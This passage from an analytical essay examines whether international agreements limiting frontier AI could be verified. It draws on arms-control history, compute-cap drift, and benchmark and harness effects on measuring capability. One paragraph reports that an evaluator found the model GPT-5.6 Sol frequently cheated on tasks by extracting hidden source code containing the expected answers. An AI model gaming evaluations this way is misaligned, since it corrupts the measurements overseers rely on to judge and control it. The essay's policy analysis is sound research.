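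An independent inspectorate might help if it reported only whether each state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep rival intelligence services out. New technology could help or do harm. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* proposes judging it by its effects on what a state can detect alone, concealment, and "demonstrable control over information". The last may matter most for AI inspections, because the inspected state needs convincing evidence that a device cannot collect more than it should, and the inspectors' own assurances won't provide it.

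### Iraq, and navies without inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had little reason to trust its own intelligence, which had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war. Outsiders discovered most of the biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. In 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996.

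Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors because inspections endangered Saddam himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to palaces or to that office's sites.

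Captured recordings support this account. In them, Saddam and his officials discuss whether to accept an inspection request that might threaten the regime's internal security. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had something to hide. A government can thus mistake a rival's fear of espionage for evidence of a violation, and AI inspectors refused entry to a server room would have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

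Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This is harder to accept because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay permanently. The conclusion also depends on the United States leaving Saddam in power once it was satisfied about his weapons, although it had spent years trying to remove him.

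Their second case is the period between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties did not provide for inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but governments thought one that small hardly mattered.

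The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, whose strength depended heavily on conscripts and civilian factories that a government could quickly turn to military use. Inspections could have dealt with this problem. Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament after 1918, and Britain and France thought the system had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

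The American worry fits the model exactly, but the British one fits less well because Britain was partly hiding its weakness from France, which depended on a British guarantee against German attack. Inspection would have damaged the alliance as well as helped an enemy. A state that was weaker in AI than others believed might refuse inspectors for similar reasons.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, explains the naval success differently. He writes that the Washington treaty limited battleships and fortified bases to favour defence over attack in the Pacific. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman say they found little support for this kind of explanation in the official transcripts and internal papers they read. The powers did discuss banning offensive weapons, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Maurer's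 concerns why governments wanted the limits and Coe and Vaynman's concerns why those governments could do without inspectors.

The appendix shows that the United States, an open society, often shared the Soviet Union's fears about inspection. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. American officials privately decided that inspecting the relevant factories was not in their own interest, because it might reveal warhead designs. At times the United States proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and give it the moral high ground. The freeze failed, and the later SALT I agreement succeeded once satellites made it possible to count launchers without anyone's permission.

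Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the cases they chose make up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes in those cases were therefore high, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since governments had other reasons to compete.

### Whether both sides want a limit

The model assumes that conflict always destroys something, so both states can gain from a deal that avoids it. It also assumes that the only uncertainty is whether B is secretly arming. Real governments may also disagree about how much they would lose in a race and who would win it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce one, and he did not think they were.

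He gives two reasons. First, leaders did not think failing to agree would be very harmful. Only the Cuban Missile Crisis had made the danger of nuclear war vivid, and nothing comparable had happened since. Second, governments hold out for better terms and worry that if they seem eager, the other side will demand concessions on something else. An American official would not want to help Russia in Ukraine in exchange for an arms agreement, for example. Even a new crisis might not help, because a government that gained from brinkmanship could decide to keep using it.

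A state that expects to win a race outright has a simpler reason to refuse. In the earlier example with 20 units of value, A might expect a race to give it a lasting lead worth 17, even after paying for the race. A deal is still possible if B agrees with this forecast, because B can accept the remaining 3 units. But if B expects to catch up and values its own prospects in the race at 8, the two states would need at least 25 units between them, so no division of 20 can satisfy both.

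Coe and Vaynman argue that even believers in nuclear superiority should want to achieve it as cheaply as possible, so such beliefs alone cannot prevent a deal. Their argument requires the weaker side to accept that it would lose and then sign an agreement that confirms it. Governments sometimes impose such terms. Maurer describes arms control for advantage, in which a state tries to limit its rivals more than itself, and cites the naval ratio of ten to six that Britain and the United States imposed on Japan. Japan cheated on its commitments and eventually abandoned the treaties.

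The usual reply to a confident leader is that it cannot count on staying ahead. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union refused the freeze proposed in 1964 partly because it would have left the country with fewer weapons than the United States. Eight years later, SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more submarine launchers than the United States. An AI leader has another reason to doubt that its lead will last, because a rival that stole its best model's weights would skip the training run that produced them. If A takes these risks seriously, it should value the race at less than 17.

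That reply is persuasive about leads in general, but it may not convince a government that thinks a lead in AI is different. If AI systems could speed up the research that improves them, a small lead might grow before a rival could catch up. A government that cannot tell how far ahead it is may seek a deal as insurance, or it may assume it is far ahead and continue without one.

Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States shares too few interests with China and Russia to make any meaningful deal. He writes that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it. He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least, since countries that agree on their goals have little reason to limit each other's weapons.

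The record does not support so strong a claim. The Soviet Union also opposed the American-led order, yet it accepted resident inspectors under the INF Treaty. Trachtenberg would answer that Moscow signed agreements for advantage and cheated when it could, which was sometimes true. But states that want different international orders can still reach an agreement if each prefers it to having none. Maurer finds that successful agreements have served several different purposes at once.

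### Politics at home

Other writers blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, thinks that politics that punish compromise, new technologies, and rivalries among more than two powers all helped undo the nuclear agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections were harmless, a government could accept as much monitoring as its most suspicious faction demanded.

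More intrusive inspections can win over hawks who want better verification, but not politicians who oppose the bargain itself. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it as not worth the concessions.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), is more hopeful about domestic politics. It argues that political upheaval can make arms control more likely, because a new leader or a wave of unrest makes rivals less sure what to expect from each other. States that used to trust each other begin to hedge by replacing informal understandings with written agreements, which they monitor lightly. States that expected each other to cheat may decide that cooperation is now worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring.

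Vaynman's argument does not require the rival's new leaders to be reformers. She describes uncertainty as greatest when a state thinks there is an even chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat. If the state had put that chance at 90 percent, a confusing change of government in the rival could move the estimate closer to 50 percent and make an agreement worth trying. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders meant to cooperate. The two countries signed the INF Treaty three months later, and Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped.

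Vaynman has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, so her evidence covers far more than the famous Cold War treaties. But she assumes in her book that states can gain from mutual restraint and does not try to settle whether they do, so the book does not rebut the view that the leader in AI would lose by stopping. If the United States and China did risk an agreement after a change of leadership, her theory suggests that they would want intensive monitoring. They would still have to find a form of monitoring that neither side could use for espionage.

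## Telling military from civilian use

How closely inspectors must look, and how much else they learn by looking, depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so having a civilian use can't explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. The paper attributes the difference to two properties, distinguishability and integration.

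Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship has heavy armour and large guns, and a cargo ship has neither.
- Development pathway: a state may need different equipment and methods to make the military version, or it may use the same ones.
- Deployment pattern: armed forces may keep the technology in different places from civilians, or operate it differently.
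- Conversion speed: the longer a state needs to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since a cheap technology spreads further. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones. The inspectors might also learn the weak points of other military drones, how many the country could build in a war, and the design of a valuable power system.

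In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability makes it harder to detect enough cheating, and high integration makes closer inspection more dangerous for the inspected state.

### Twenty-nine episodes

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. They counted five of them twice because those technologies changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes. The tables in *Dual Use Deception* sort the episodes into four groups.

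| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Agreements in all, though in 3 only ones imposed on defeated states |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Agreements in 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | One agreement, without verification |

Most conventional weapons are easy to recognise but widely integrated, so states avoided or restricted inspections. In eight of these cases, they relied only on their own intelligence. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

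Nuclear technology is the reverse. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often find a nuclear facility on their own, but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspecting it. States accepted intrusive inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about an army or an air force. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but raised no concern about the country's other defences.

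Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Outside it, 21 of 24 episodes produced some agreement, compared with one of five inside. The difference is large, but five episodes are few and the authors assigned the ratings themselves. One of the five is motor vehicles, for which they record no attempt at an agreement. Their prediction of "modest" prospects for the two middle groups is also hard to refute. They count both a failed missile freeze and the successful Chemical Weapons Convention as strong support for it. The technologies that moved between groups are better evidence, because the same rivals faced a different problem a few years later.

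### Missiles and space launchers

By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so analysts could see a rocket without knowing what it was for. To verify the missile freeze it proposed in 1964, the United States therefore asked to inspect space facilities as well as missile sites, and the Soviet Union refused.

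Over the next few years, missiles and space launchers became less alike. Both governments put their missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack. They made space launchers larger to lift heavier payloads, kept them on liquid fuel and launched them from well-known sites above ground. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space launchers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and SALT I followed in 1972.

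Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making that agreement possible. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites could already photograph the launch sites when the freeze failed, and that the rockets changed independently of the satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because a photograph helps only if missiles and space launchers look different in it, and counting silos across a continent takes many good photographs. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by the time of the agreement, which made a limit more attractive to it. But this doesn't explain why the United States needed inspectors in 1964 and could do without them eight years later.

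### Three failures over anti-satellite weapons

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s satellites were used for a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could generally tell what a Soviet one was for. A 1966 American report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons but did not provide for verification, and American officials relied on their own intelligence.

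During the 1970s, military and civilian satellites came to use similar orbits and do similar work. The United States and the Soviet Union also developed crewed spacecraft that could dock with other craft. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Meanwhile, armed forces began to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to sell satellite services.

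The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could disclose enough information to "create an unacceptable risk".

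The talks had stalled before the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although other scholars blame their failure on the collapse of US–Soviet relations that followed it. In June 1979 the two governments had also signed SALT II, a further agreement on long-range missiles. The third round of talks failed while they were agreeing to inspect each other's missiles under the INF Treaty. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because the rivals and the years are the same and only the technology differs.

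Some of Reagan's officials may have cited verification as an excuse because they did not want a ban. That is less plausible for the Carter administration, which set out to negotiate a verifiable ban and had privately expected since 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the dead zone. It bans the weapons but provides for no inspections. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

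Governments later tried to fill the gap. In 1992 and 1993 their experts examined 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance and sampling inside laboratories. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and biodefence, but thinks the nature of the technology made the politics harder.

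Vaynman and Volpe consider the Biological Weapons Convention so flawed that it mostly supports their theory. Chemical weapons fit the theory less well. Their tables rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same way, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, little integration into armed forces and wide integration into the economy. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases that inspectors can handle. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, and chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. Either something outside the ratings separates the two technologies, or Vaynman and Volpe grouped them partly by whether arms control had worked.

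The chemical case suggests that inspection can be possible despite a large civilian industry if the armed forces make little use of the technology. Even so, states have been cautious about the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool, the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), citing a 2021 source, notes that no state had ever demanded one.

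### Where frontier AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, and a model's weights seem to belong there on every attribute. The file looks the same whether a bank or an air force runs it. Developers can train one general model for both customers, and both can run it on similar servers. Conversion is probably fast too. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe expect that retraining could convert a civilian system to military use in hours rather than months. They don't test that estimate, and installing a model in a weapon would take further work. But a model that already plans supply routes for a retailer may need little change to plan them for an army.

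Military workloads are also hard to tell from civilian ones. An observer outside a data centre can't tell from its power draw which customer's queries the chips are processing, and inspecting the workloads directly would expose other users' secrets.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, arguing that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible" because both use the same models, techniques and hardware. That conclusion is too strong. Soviet missiles and space launchers shared their boosters in 1962, but within a decade analysts could tell them apart, largely by how the two governments deployed them. Vaynman and Volpe also credit *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), by Alan Hickey, with showing that how easily military and civilian AI can be told apart varies between a model's development and its deployment. Military and civilian systems may be distinguishable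 even if they run copies of the same weights.

The 2025 chapter therefore proposes that governments deliberately separate military AI from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require armed forces to run AI on isolated networks, use special chips or embed a verifiable watermark. Members would make these standards a condition of selling military AI to anyone else.

The rocket precedent offers limited support for this plan. Each government separated its missiles from its space launchers because silos protected the missiles and open sites suited heavy payloads. An air force has less reason to separate its AI from commercial AI, since it gains from using the best commercial models. A cheater could also leave the watermark off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a state could also use nominally civilian chips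 for forbidden military work. Unless states trust their intelligence agencies to find every sensitive facility, they might have to verify all civilian use as well. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel works only if a secret lead would be short and of limited value.

Daley writes that very large training clusters sit "uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. Their size gives a rival a fair chance of finding them, but it still would not know what they are for, because one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The American official had the same difficulty with nuclear plants in 1967.

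Military and civilian uses of clusters are therefore indistinguishable, but it is harder to say whether clusters are integrated. They are expensive and few, like nuclear plants, but they can do almost any kind of computing. Daley lists what a monitor might learn inside, including how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. Inspectors at a civilian reactor learn nothing comparable about the rest of a state's forces. As governments and companies use them now, large clusters are in the dead zone, though nearer its edge than model weights are. A government could move some clusters out of it, closer to the nuclear case, by keeping military and intelligence work elsewhere, but its rivals would then ask what the excluded facilities were doing.

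### A gap in the evidence

None of the 29 episodes closely resembles AI. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They excluded components (their example is a microprocessor), technologies that improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production. In the chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they describe AI as an enabling technology, like the internal combustion engine. Their rule would exclude both AI chips and AI models.

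Vaynman and Volpe had a good reason to exclude enabling technologies such as electricity from their study. Most of them would have counted as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and states have never agreed to limit them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. States also had little to gain from limiting something like electricity, so the lack of agreements may have nothing to do with verification. But the exclusion leaves the study without a case in which rivals badly wanted to limit an enabling technology and tried. Vaynman and Volpe extrapolate reasonably from satellites, drones and cyber weapons, but they are too confident when they call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable".

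The nuclear case narrows the gap a little, because the rating there covered the capacity to produce fissile material, which is an input to a weapon. States agreed to inspect that input, and a limit on large clusters would also apply to an input.

### Limiting every large run

Inspectors need to tell military from civilian use only if an agreement allows one and forbids the other. An agreement that forbids every training run above a threshold, or requires states to declare every such run, applies equally to military and civilian runs, whoever orders them. Daley's reference case works this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise deals with general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as a possible separate target. It assumes that the likely violators are governments that might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

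This is the best answer to Vaynman and Volpe, but it could place a heavy burden on companies. States have usually tried to preserve civilian uses when they limited weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let them produce fissile material for peaceful purposes if inspectors could check it. A cap on all large runs would stop companies from training the models they expect to be most valuable. Requiring companies to declare runs would burden them much less, but it would also do less to restrain either side.

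Both versions would have to cover military data centres. If those were exempt, a state could move a forbidden run into one, and inspectors would again need to know which buildings were really military. Governments would therefore have to allow some monitoring where they least want it. Inspectors would no longer have to establish a run's purpose, but they would still have to tell a large training run from other work on the same chips, and integration would make their presence as risky as before.

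Such a limit also would not stop an army from using models that the agreement permits. Vaynman and Volpe suggest addressing this problem with rules on behaviour, which states can check by observing what others do rather than what they own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, where others were most likely to notice it. But under such rules, a state can respond only after the harm has occurred.

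## Whether one state can observe another's AI capability

Inspectors don't need to know what a training run is for if every large run is limited, but this approach relies on a run's size indicating reasonably well what the finished model can do. A government without a treaty also has to judge a rival's AI from whatever it can observe when it tries to deter the rival or decides how hard to race it.

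Inputs such as chips, electricity and spending are the easiest to see. Test scores are available for the models that a rival releases. What the rival could do with its models in a conflict matters most, but nobody can observe that directly in peacetime. Rivals could intercept telemetry from the missile itself during a flight, whereas a developer can test an AI model inside its own building without transmitting anything.

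Observers often infer too much about a state's AI capability from its inputs, such as electricity and researchers. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes several examples in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. An abundant input reveals little about capability if something else limits the developer. Chips are the scarce input, which is one reason most proposals focus on compute.

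### Why training compute serves as a proxy

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several more reasons to monitor compute. Frontier models need a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Few companies have enough. Large computing facilities are easier to detect than data or algorithms, and governments can measure and restrict compute. The board also says that even developers have difficulty directly verifying many properties of their own models, which is partly why compute is a more attractive target for verification.

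Compute does predict capability when other things are equal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama model families, because models in the same family share a training recipe. The average k across the three families is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to C. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than its GPT-4.5.

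A rival can estimate F from outside, but it can't see b. GPT-5 shows how much b can matter. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. An analyst who knew only the size of the two final training runs would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

The reason was a change in how developers divide their compute. They used to spend about 100 times as much on the initial training run (pre-training) as on the training that follows it (post-training). Around September 2024 they found better post-training techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. A developer that would have spent $200 million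 on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also thinks OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Watching OpenAI's data centres would not have shown how much compute a final training run used, because most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

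A developer can also save compute by training a model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models. Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted in this way. These are American accusations, but if they are right, anyone who judged Chinese models by Chinese training compute alone would underestimate them.

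In War on the Rocks, Daley calls training compute a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. This is a reasonable argument for treating compute as a signal that something important is under way, but a weaker one for a fixed compute cap, which has to remain a meaningful limit for years.

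### How a fixed cap drifts

Finke expects models to keep improving under a fixed cap. Suppose two states agree to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, so that the same capability takes a third of the compute, after two years a permitted run can produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap began. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the equivalent is 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table gives results for other rates, along with the cap needed after two years to hold capability at its starting level.

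| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁶ FLOP is worth after two years | Cap needed by then to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

The drift also makes a forbidden model easier to hide. Ten thousand of the accelerators in the earlier example would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years of drift at 6× a year, a thousand of them could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days.

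The figure of 6× is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. They find that b has risen by about 0.30 a year among the leading models. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 a year in total, so on these figures more than half of recent progress would have continued under a fixed cap. However, k differed considerably across the three Llama families, and the resulting estimates run from 1× (no drift) to 50× a year.

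Other researchers have not narrowed this down. The estimates that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1× to 300× a year. The article's author guesses 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. Researchers have few long data series because developers often don't publish their training compute and models soon reach the top score on any one test. None of the estimates fully captures gains in post-training, where much of the recent effort has gone. Qian cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training would take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024.

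The answer also depends on whose progress one measures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability halves about every two months. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. But if it is roughly right, compute requirements would fall faster for a violator copying an existing model than for a developer trying to build something new.

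One good reason to think a cap would drift more slowly than these figures suggest is that some improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from developers using the same few ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop that growth in run size. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below frontier scale. The article also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. That year is closer to the conditions under a cap than the experiments are.

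The states could lower the cap every year, but they would have to agree on a rate, and the plausible rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Lowering the cap too slowly would let capability grow, and lowering it too fast would soon prohibit modest commercial runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that proving a model stayed under a FLOP limit does not prove that the limit achieves its purpose.

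### What a test score depends on

Testing the model itself avoids the problem of drift, but the score also depends on how the tester runs the model.

A model's capability depends partly on how much computation it uses when it answers. A cap on training compute doesn't count this computation, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without another training run. Capability also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

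ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores on the same day in September 2026 for the model's performance on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

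| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, although Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. In the other harness, effort barely changed the score. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

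Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, while the other score is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools would get. A foreign agency that obtained the weights without the tools could easily underestimate the model. It is also easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness.

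METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

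METR had the developer's help, including access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version. An intelligence agency testing a rival's model would normally have less access. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### From a score to a military advantage

Even an accurate score is a limited guide to what people can do with a model. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's overall capability index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A single ranking can also hide differences between fields. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that when GPT-6 Astra led the same index in September, it led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

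The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" militarily because armies take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, tells the outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage depends more on access to operational data, links to command systems and speed of deployment. A rival's test scores don't measure any of these factors.

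This is convincing for uses such as logistics or targeting, which depend on equipment and training. It is less convincing for attacks on computer networks, which a small team could carry out from a data centre without waiting for the rest of the army. A rival's use of AI could therefore change fastest in such attacks, and observers are least able to predict it there. A few months could matter, and how much would depend on the victim's defences as well as the attacker's model.

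### What public models reveal

Despite these problems, the United States and China know a good deal about each other's models, because companies release them to win customers. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American agency can run the models on its own machines and test them as often as it likes. Chinese developers can pay to use many American models, and if the accusations of distillation are true, some developers have studied those models very closely.

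The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model to date. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two with private questions that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly equal to the American models of that spring, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5. So one government can check a rival developer's claims without the developer's cooperation, at least when the weights are public.

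Other estimates differ only moderately. The Cipher Brief cites some assessments that put the lag at three to six months and one from Epoch AI that puts it at about seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. CAISI found that the gap was widening, but The Decoder points to an independent index on which it had stayed fairly steady. The Decoder also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

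China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure and the eight-month estimate can both be right, even though 3 percent sounds much smaller. In Ho and colleagues' model, scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, so the same difference in capability can produce a large gap in scores on a hard test and a small one on an easy test. If the leader scores 50 percent on a hard test and the follower 27 percent, the same difference could give them 98 and 95 percent on an easy test with the same slope. Each government can therefore cite whichever accurate figure suits it.

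Because the lag is short, the American government can also get a rough idea of what Chinese models will do next year by testing American models now. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. Observers may also be able to use public scores to detect a sudden increase in the rate of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which the rate had not changed, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

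This is probably good enough for judging the general balance between the two countries. It is much less useful for enforcing a ceiling on capability, because it covers only the models each side has chosen to release.

### Models kept unreleased

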